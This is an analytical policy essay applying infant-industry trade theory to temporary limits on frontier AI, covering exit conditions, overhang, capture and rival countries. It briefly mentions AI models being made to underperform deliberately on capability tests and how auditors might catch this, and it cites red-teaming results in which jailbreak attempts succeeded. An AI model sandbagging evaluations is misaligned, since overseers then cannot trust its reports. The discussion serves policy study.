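Like Melitz's import quota, a risk threshold would loosen in practice as safety capacity grew. A company that made its systems safer could go faster without a change in the law. But assessors would have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened, under pressure from companies whose training runs depended on their estimates. A government could also use biased assessments to punish a company it disliked, which is harder to do with a compute rule that treats every company alike.

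OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on November 30 that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Labs would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of about 10, and a better model has a lower perplexity.

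Perplexity is a single number that outsiders could calculate if they had access to the model. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expects that limits based on perplexity would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. Even a perfect measure would only show when labs had reached a limit, and someone would still have to judge whether their safeguards were good enough to go past it.

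### A nine-year law and a 72-hour order

ARI's plan is the only one in the table with a sunset clause for the whole law, which would lapse after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Congress's auditors would review each part of the law before then. The law would apply to developers that spend at least $100 million a year on training and have begun or finished training a model with at least 10²⁶ calculations. A federal regulator would set minimum safety standards for them. The technical rules could change, but each new set would have to protect the public at least as well as the last.

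Under that combination, protection would never fall during the nine years and could then disappear in a day. The WTO, by contrast, requires governments to ease long safeguards gradually. States could keep stricter laws of their own, and the drop would be smaller in those that did. At the deadline, developers would only need to block a renewal, whereas the nuclear industry had to win one each time the Price-Anderson Act was due to expire.

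ARI's emergency orders would lapse much sooner. Senior officials could immediately halt the development or use of a dangerous model, but the order would expire after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. If it did not rule within a fixed period, the order would lapse anyway. Under this proposal, the government could not have kept its order against Fable 5 in force for 18 days without going to court.

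The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after events such as a loss of control, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026). Rep. Lieu, one of the bill's backers, says a developer that ignored a shutdown order could have to pay up to $20 million a day.

### Finke's seven types of condition

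Most work on limiting AI concerns the restrictions themselves, but Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines how they would end. In Finke's scenario, NATO's members and China agree to cap the compute that anyone may use to train an AI model. They would raise the cap in steps as they met certain conditions, and a high enough cap would effectively end the agreement.

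Finke looked for precedents in arms control and environmental treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement. None specified a condition for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit clauses mostly cover how a single country can leave. Diplomats therefore have little experience with the kind of end condition that a temporary limit on AI would need.

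Finke grades seven types of condition on four criteria. Accuracy means the condition reflects the real level of risk, even if companies try to satisfy it on paper or opponents of AI try to keep the limit in place. Verifiability means everyone can tell when the parties have met it. Sovereignty means countries keep enough freedom to change course, and precedent means similar conditions have worked before.

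| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition for relaxing the limit | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
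| Conditions to be specified later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

A fixed time limit is easy to verify, but developers who expect it to lapse can use the time to prepare for a faster restart. The AI Futures Project has a similar worry about compute that piles up unused during an international agreement. It calls this compute "dry tinder" because the extra chips could make AI advance very quickly once the agreement ended.

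The absence of incidents is a weak condition for ending a limit, mainly because a quiet period under the limit is little evidence of what would happen without it. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could also cause an incident on purpose. The condition is appealing because people already count incidents. One tracker recorded 370 AI-related incidents in 2025.

Preparedness covers safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, for example by defending against cyberattacks. Finke considers it the most accurate condition but leaves open how to measure it. A council of experts could decide whether it has been met, though governments might disagree with the council about which risks matter most. A narrower condition might require a capable model that resists every attempt to make it produce harmful material.

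An experiment that Finke describes illustrates how officials who rely on such a test could relax a limit too early. In 2025 Zou and colleagues reported that testers had attacked an AI system for 3,000 hours, and none had got harmful output on all ten test cases. In an open public challenge, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

Finke ranks accuracy as the most important criterion, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, but does not combine the grades into a score. A rough score could give 3 points for high, 2 for medium and 1 for low, and weight the criteria 4, 3, 2 and 1 in Finke's order. Preparedness would come first with 23 points out of 30, ahead of the absence of incidents with 21 and a fixed time limit with 19. With equal weights, the fixed time limit would come first. The choice between ending limits on a set date and ending them when a result is reached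 therefore depends largely on how much accuracy matters compared with the other criteria.

Finke compares these types with conditions from a 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues, who would also cap training compute by international agreement. Their conditions include an "established consensus about the efficacy of ASI-alignment methods" (ASI means artificial superintelligence) and "strong misuse and proliferation controls". They also want a globally monitored AI project that "proceeds with due caution".

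Researchers could largely meet the first condition if they could agree on what counts as evidence. Governments and companies could build the controls against misuse, and incident records might then show how well they worked. The global project depends on rival countries, and if the condition required a particular country to join, that country could keep the limit in force by refusing.

If all three conditions are necessary, the limit ends only when the last one is met. If each independently had a 60% chance of being met within ten years, the chance that all three would be met by then would be only about 22%. Scher and colleagues' conditions would make an early end less likely, but their limit could easily last longer than the danger, or longer than the countries that agreed to it are willing to keep it.

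### Five years, two more, and four months' notice

Finke recommends an initial term of five years. The parties would create an organisation at the start, and it would use that time to propose conditions for relaxing the limit. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes in society. If the parties could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

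Finke's proposal is modeled on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members first committed to research and left binding measures for later. Finke would impose the limit on AI immediately and leave only the exit conditions for later. Negotiators could then see how the limit affected safety research before deciding what should end it.

The plan is weakest if the parties deadlock at the end of the fifth year. Extending the limit would presumably require their agreement, and without it the limit would lapse. A government that wanted to resume the race could therefore reject every proposed condition and wait. As a partial remedy, Finke suggests letting a chosen group of members approve the conditions if unanimous agreement seems too unlikely. That would stop some countries from blocking a deal, but it might also make them less willing to join.

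A country could leave earlier after extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice. Finke bases this number on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to match the leaders. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have roughly that long to respond. The notice period would be fairly short, at the 28th percentile among 86 international agreements in an earlier study.

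If no outside country had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. Countries have used similar clauses in controversial ways. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and many governments do not recognise North Korea's 2003 withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A government that regretted an AI agreement could also describe ordinary competition as an extraordinary event, and its five-year promise would then bind it for only four months.

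### The dispute over capture and China

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg*. The concern is that a large company can afford evaluators and compliance staff while its smaller competitors cannot, so it may benefit from strict rules that it claims to accept for the public good. Several proposals partly address this by exempting small companies. California's bill would cover only five labs, and ARI's spending threshold would exclude most developers.

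Even with exemptions, limits can protect whichever company is ahead. If each company may use 5% of its compute to improve capabilities, the company with the most chips still has the most compute for research. A newcomer with many chips but few customers might struggle to meet the AI Futures Project's 70% minimum. Amodei's waiting period would probably have the opposite effect, because it restricts the company that has just built a much stronger model and gives its rivals time to catch up.

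Amodei also supports rules that would be inconvenient for Anthropic. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his view that federal law should not weaken companies' existing liability for harm and should leave states free to go further in most areas. A company that wanted only protection from competition would probably not ask for either. But Anthropic could sincerely want safer AI and still gain from the rules it proposes, so we cannot tell from its motives whom the rules would favour.

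Other supporters of limits have tried to reduce the companies' influence. Khanna says the Human Control Over AI Act came from talks with safety nonprofits, not from what AI executives wanted. ARI proposes that a fund run by the regulator pay private evaluators. It would also cap the share of an evaluator's revenue that can come from one developer and rotate evaluators between companies. Newsom, whose complaint is almost the opposite of Sacks's, says Trump has left regulation to the companies and allowed "the fox to guard the henhouse".

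The White House also objects to strict regulation. Trump told foreign leaders in November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*. Earlier that month, he had accepted the idea of guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed*.

The administration's own conduct is less consistent. It seems willing to hold models back but reluctant to accept binding rules about when it may do so. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. ARI says the administration regularly blocks the release of frontier models on criteria it has not specified.

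The AI Futures Project accepts that competition with China limits how long the United States can slow down alone. It puts the American lead at about four to eight months. But it estimates that if American companies stopped completely, China would need about a year to catch up, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and algorithms. A slowdown would leave them less to copy, and American companies could use the time to protect their models from theft.

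The AI Futures Project says the United States could speed up again if China came close to catching up. A purely American limit would then end when China was about to catch up, even if safety capacity was still too weak. None of the bills contains this exit condition.

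## What changes when the restricted industry is the source of the risk

If safety capacity is the infant industry, a temporary limit on frontier AI restricts the industry that creates the danger. Tariff mistakes made consumers pay too much or kept weak industries alive too long, but ending a limit on AI too early could cause a catastrophe. The comparison can therefore fail on five points: how to tell when safety capacity has matured, how it improves, who tries to distort the rule, what happens when the limit ends, and what rivals do in the meantime. The trade, nuclear, biology and chip cases provide evidence on each point, but applying them to AI is an inference.

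### Maturity without a world price

Anyone could compare American tinplate prices with Welsh ones, and export sales gave a similar check on Korean steel. No market price or sales figure measures the safety of an AI model. Testers can show that a model resisted particular attacks, but not that it would resist every attack. They also can't calculate how often a catastrophe occurs from past cases if it has never happened.

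*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements, under heavy pressure to let AI progress continue. Westover expects this to lead to "safetywashing or regulatory capture", where companies continue as before but with a stamp of approval. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) agrees that contested judgements are unavoidable for now. Lifland would still let the government block models, because companies are even less likely to weigh the risks in the public's interest.

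Developers also hold much of the evidence about the risk. In Ravikumar and colleagues' model, a protected industry hides its maturity to keep its subsidy, whereas a restricted AI developer has an incentive to appear safe before it is. The AI Futures Project warns that a company might make its models deliberately underperform on capability tests to avoid stricter limits. It thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on the tested tasks and reviewing the company's research for signs of it.

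Regulators could instead check how companies use their compute, which is easier. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly disclose this use and that independent auditors verify the figures. In their example, a company spends 64% of its compute on capability research and 4% on other research. An auditor could verify that split, but it wouldn't show whether the research succeeded. Brazilian computer makers met their research quotas largely by adapting imported designs, and an AI company could likewise devote a great deal of compute to safety research without learning much.

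*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith 2026) distinguishes the ability to develop AI safely from the ability to evaluate its risk. For a protected manufacturer, becoming more efficient and showing it are nearly the same thing, because lower costs show up in its prices. AI researchers could solve a safety problem without being able to prove it, which would keep a limit in force too long. They could also wrongly believe they had solved it.

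Maturity is easier to judge when the hazard is narrow and testable, as it was with recombinant DNA. With AI, a government would have better evidence for ending a limit on one dangerous ability, such as writing a particular kind of cyberattack, than for ending a limit meant to prevent a loss of human control.

### Learning from models that the limit holds back

A tariff lets the infant industry keep practising, but a limit on training can deprive safety researchers of the models they most need to study. A limit on public release is less of a problem, at least for researchers at the company that trained the model.

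How much this matters depends on whether research on today's models will still be useful for stronger ones. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an 18-month period that begins with AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with AI that surpasses top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, the chance of catastrophe over the period is 75%, a figure based on the AI Futures Project's judgement, not on measurement. A 12-month pause at the start, with the freed compute going to safety research, reduces the chance to 15%.

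Gan then assumes that early research is less useful. Safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period, and half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies by then. Under these assumptions, the best time to pause is about nine months in, but waiting until then instead of pausing immediately reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 30% to 27%. If only one assumption holds, waiting gains almost nothing. In this scenario, the need for better models to study is a weak reason to postpone a limit. However, the scenario starts with very capable AI, so it does not contradict Amodei's view that a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little.

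The philosopher Nick Bostrom finds in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that under many assumptions it is best to move quickly to highly capable AI and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. Researchers could use the pause to study the finished system.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives reasons to stop before a dangerous model exists. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster with a few chips can run it. Companies also make many copies of a model during training, and nobody knows how to prove to another country that every copy is gone. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would therefore have to monitor even small clusters, which is much harder than monitoring a few large data centres.

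The biologists studying recombinant DNA also had to create some of the hazard to study it, and they relied on containment. A limit on AI could similarly let approved researchers study restricted models on isolated machines. But the AI Futures Project expects most AI research to mix safety and capability work, so this exemption would also let some of the restricted work continue. Researchers might also have to accept tight security and give up some of the outside checking that makes safety research convincing.

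### Capture from both directions

Restricted AI developers would lobby to end a limit, whereas protected steelmakers lobby to keep a tariff. Barnett expects AI companies to gain political and economic power and use it against restraint, as they already do against attempts at regulation. Barnett also cites a report that one AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit critics. The companies may also win public support more easily as more people and businesses depend on AI.

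But companies may support limits that hurt their rivals more than themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when its chief executive called for a slower one. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself, even if the concern is genuine. Amodei acknowledges that a leading company can do more to pull others towards responsible practices, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

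The two kinds of lobbying may not cancel out. A large company could ask for strict rules about who may train frontier models and lenient rules about what approved developers may do with them. If it got both, the law would protect it from competition without making its models much safer. Legislators would notice this more easily if they judged the entry rules and the safety rules separately.

Other people may want a limit to outlast its usefulness. Finke expects that some might spend resources to keep an international agreement in force even if safe development had become possible. Auditors, testing firms and agency staff would depend on the limit for work, and their influence would grow with safety capacity, as the lobby's does in Xu's model of tariffs. The testers might also be right that the danger remained, but outsiders would find it hard to tell because the people with the best information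 would have a financial interest in the answer.

### What builds up during a pause

Companies may be able to advance unusually fast after a pause in AI development, because chips and algorithms can improve during the pause. Researchers call this an overhang. Gan assumes that a company's compute doubles every six months, which would give it 16 times as much after two years. Barnett reports estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the low end, two years of progress would make each chip nine times as useful, so the company would restart with the equivalent of 144 times its original compute. The AI Futures Project warns that the company could also spend the pause generating training data for later use.

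That calculation assumes that investors would keep buying chips for work the law forbids. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues instead that a pause would reduce investment in hardware and research and that fewer people would enter the field. The resulting shortages would together slow the restart. But companies that could still sell their existing models would have good reason to keep buying chips to run them, so the effect depends on what the pause allows.

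Researchers also disagree about how much compute limits slow algorithmic progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that researchers need compute to test new ideas, so slower compute growth also slows algorithmic progress. In its illustrative forecast, AI that can complete month-long software tasks with a 50% success rate arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) found that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Caps might have more effect if they were set at one-tenth to one-hundredth of the compute used to train frontier models in 2025. Barnett thinks governments would probably have to restrict some research as well to hold AI back for more than a few months.

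A partial pause leaves even more room for progress. Lifland estimates that delaying a pre-training run by six weeks while other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days.

There is little historical evidence of overhangs. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* found no clear case. A commenter on the article suggested land speed records as a partial example and the US navy between the world wars as a possible one. But the size of a navy mostly depends on how threatened a country feels, so the second example may have little to do with technology. The lack of precedents is only mildly reassuring, since few governments have halted a technology while its main input doubled every six months.

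A pause could reduce the total danger even if development restarts quickly. In Gan's scenario, if a company pauses for a year at the start, learns nothing about safety, and then resumes with more compute, the chance of catastrophe falls by almost 5 percentage points because the company spends less time with each of the dangerous later models. Gan assumes that a given step in capability is equally risky at any speed. If testers need time to react to each step, a pause followed by a fast restart could be worse than no pause. Even on Gan's assumption, the same pause increases the risk if it starts after about month 13, because the company then spends a year holding a model that is already dangerous.

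The government could prevent a jump after a pause by also limiting the compute companies use when they restart. In Gan's scenario, compute quadruples in a year, so a company that starts a year late can follow its original path with one eighth of its compute instead of half. If the law held it to one eighth, its models would improve no faster than they would have without the pause, and the rest of the compute could go to safety research and customers. Harley-Davidson's tariff and WTO safeguards also avoid a sudden change at the end, by loosening in steps. After an AI pause, however, the permitted share of compute would have to start lower than before the pause just to keep progress at the same speed.

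### Rivals outside the limit

Foreign competitors cannot easily undo an infant-industry tariff because the government controls its own border, but a national limit on AI leaves foreign developers free to continue. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) builds on the AI Futures Project's estimate that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. In Gan's scenario, the rival starts six months behind and at first gets 81% of its progress from copying the leader, but has less left to copy as it gets closer.

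A rule can therefore make the leader's models safer but the world more dangerous. In Gan's scenario, a monthly ceiling on risk has this effect, and so does a delay before companies may use new models for research. Both slow the leader most near the end of the period, which lets the racing rival catch up when AI is already very capable. Rules that reserve minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research spread the delay more evenly.

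If the rival agrees to pause too, each country has to worry that the other will secretly resume. That threat grows over time because both keep adding chips. At the start of the pause, the country that is behind would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. Two years later, it would need less than six months. The leader would have to detect and answer a violation within that time, so it would need increasingly expensive monitoring.

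In Gan's main example, the agreement can last about 19 months before the necessary monitoring costs more than a country gains from cooperating. If both sides also do verified safety research, it can last about 25 months, and if monitoring costs half as much, about 32. Gan chose the payoffs to illustrate the problem, so these are not forecasts for the United States and China, but all three are well short of the five years that Finke recommends. A long agreement might also have to limit the growth of compute, or make cheating much easier to detect.

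Barnett adds that governments might stockpile chips before a ban or refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. Lifland thinks making the risk very low would take many years, far longer than the American lead. Lifland would therefore stop AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, development would resume as slowly as American companies could manage without losing the lead. The first pause would be useful mainly for getting an agreement.

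### A rule for extending a limit

Suppose that a limit is about to expire and the government has to decide whether to extend it. The following rule is an illustration, not a published proposal. Extend the limit for another year if

(1 − s) × r × L > B,

where r is the reduction in the probability of catastrophe that the extra year would bring, L is the loss from a catastrophe, B is the benefit people give up by waiting a year, and s is the share of the reduction that rivals undo. If B is 1 and L is 1,000, a catastrophe is as bad as losing a thousand years of that benefit. With no rivals, the extra year has to reduce the risk by more than 0.1 percentage points. If rivals undo half the reduction, it has to be more than 0.2 points.

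| Loss from catastrophe (L), with B = 1 | Share undone by rivals (s) | Reduction in risk needed (r), in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | More than 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | More than 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | More than 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | No reduction is enough |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | More than 0.0001 |

The government should count only the reduction in risk that the next year would bring, not the reductions already achieved. Suppose that the first extra year would reduce the risk by 2 percentage points and that each later year would reduce it by half as much as the year before. With L at 1,000 and no rivals, the government should extend the limit five times. If rivals undo half of each reduction, it should extend the limit four times. With L at 1,000,000 and no rivals, it should extend the limit 15 times.

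So a very large L does not have to make the limit endless if safety research has diminishing returns and officials can measure them. But no test could distinguish a reduction of 0.0001 points from zero. At L = 1,000,000, supporters of the limit could claim every year that another extension would achieve that reduction, and nobody could refute them. Yet if r is actually zero, another year is not justified however large L is.

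The value of L is partly an ethical question. Bostrom considers only people who are alive now, and points out that 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that superintelligence might cure. That is about 62 million deaths a year, while a catastrophe that killed everyone would cause roughly 8 billion. On the very generous assumption that superintelligence would immediately prevent all the ordinary deaths, L is about 130 times B, so an extra year of delay must reduce the risk by almost 0.8 percentage points to be justified. Bostrom notes that even very long delays can be justified in theory if future generations count, because L is then far larger.

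In *full speed ahead*, Häggström finds Bostrom's case for speed abhorrent in the present circumstances. Häggström, who is 58, is one of the existing people Bostrom has in mind, and worries about dying in an AI catastrophe before turning 65.

A government also has to subtract the danger of waiting. In the paper on risk ceilings, Gan's closest equivalent to the extension rule is that another month of delay lowers the risk if m × A exceeds w, where m is how much a month of safety research reduces later danger, A is the danger still ahead, and w is the danger of keeping the current model in use for another month. At the start of Gan's scenario, m × A is about 0.119 and w is about 0.002, so a pause would lower the risk even if safety research were fifty times less productive. By about month 16, the current model is so dangerous, and so little of the danger is still ahead, that a pause with the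 usual amount of safety research no longer lowers the risk. This version assumes the company resumes at its old pace, and it leaves out the benefits people forgo during a pause.

In the extension rule, r should therefore be the net reduction, after subtracting any danger from existing models and from a jump at the end. The value of s can also exceed 1 if a rival overtakes a careful leader and adds more danger than the limit removes. In that case, another year of the limit increases the danger, and a larger L strengthens the case for ending it.

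The rule has a more basic flaw: if r is zero because nobody can make the technology safer, the limit should end even when the next model would almost certainly cause a catastrophe. In Bostrom's model, an earlier launch is usually better when safety research is very slow, since waiting achieves little. But if the initial risk is extremely high and safety barely improves, the best choice is never to launch. A government in that position would have to compare release with a permanent ban, rather than with one more year of delay.

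Developers would tend to give a low estimate of r and a high estimate of B, while an agency that wanted to keep the limit would do the opposite. The government could reduce these disputes by publishing its values for L and B when it imposed the limit, so that officials would have to estimate only r and s at each renewal. Time inconsistency would remain a problem, because a later government could change the published values when the deadline arrived.

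The first extension may also be worthwhile for what researchers learn during it. The economists Acemoglu and Lensman note that slowing AI might give people more time to identify dangers and write suitable rules. If researchers learn almost nothing in a year, that argument is weaker at the next renewal.

### Whether the infant-industry model helps

The best argument against using the model is that it treats restriction as a temporary exception. Economists who accept infant-industry protection usually want free trade afterwards, and they have good reason to worry about tariffs that never end. But unrestricted development of frontier AI may never be safe. Someone who applied Haberler's warning to AI might treat a long limit as a failure even though the danger had not changed.

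The harms from restricting too much and too little are also far more unequal than in trade. The tinplate tariff cost the United States money, but Congress could always change it, whereas nobody could reverse a loss of human control. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues that the stakes of regulating AI too much are minuscule compared with those of regulating it too little. Grace also thinks a halt is unlikely to last extremely long, because people will not forget about a technology that could be so valuable.

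The pseudonymous writer wolajacy expects the opposite in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (2026). Wolajacy argues that AI has advanced quickly because investment has grown quickly, and that investors who lost confidence during a pause might not return. A pause would then probably cause an AI winter, a long period with little money or progress. The historical cases support both possibilities, since the recombinant DNA pause was short and California's reactor ban is still in force. But demand for AI is now far stronger than demand for American reactors was in the 1980s, so a very long halt is less likely.

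The model also fits a limit with a definite end better than one that is adjusted as conditions change. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks that stopping AI and later resuming in a worse position looks like a blunder. Pacing would instead mean speeding up or slowing down depending on how well institutions were coping. Such a rule has no single moment when protection ends. The Mill and Bastable tests could still help officials decide whether to tighten or loosen the rule, but they would not determine when to repeal it.

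The best argument for the model is that it requires a government to specify what should improve during the limit. A government that cannot name the safety work it expects, or say who will pay for it, has not made an infant-industry case for waiting. It may still have other reasons to wait, such as preventing an immediate danger or gaining time to negotiate. The model also addresses the gap Finke found in existing treaties, which provide better guidance on inspections and rivals than on how to end an agreement that has succeeded.

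These arguments support using the infant-industry model to design a limit's renewals more than to decide whether to impose the limit. That decision depends mainly on how dangerous frontier AI is, which the history of tariffs can't measure. At a renewal, policymakers can use the trade record to ask more specific questions: what has improved since the last decision, whether the improvement would last without the limit, and whether the people certifying the improvement stand to gain from their answer.
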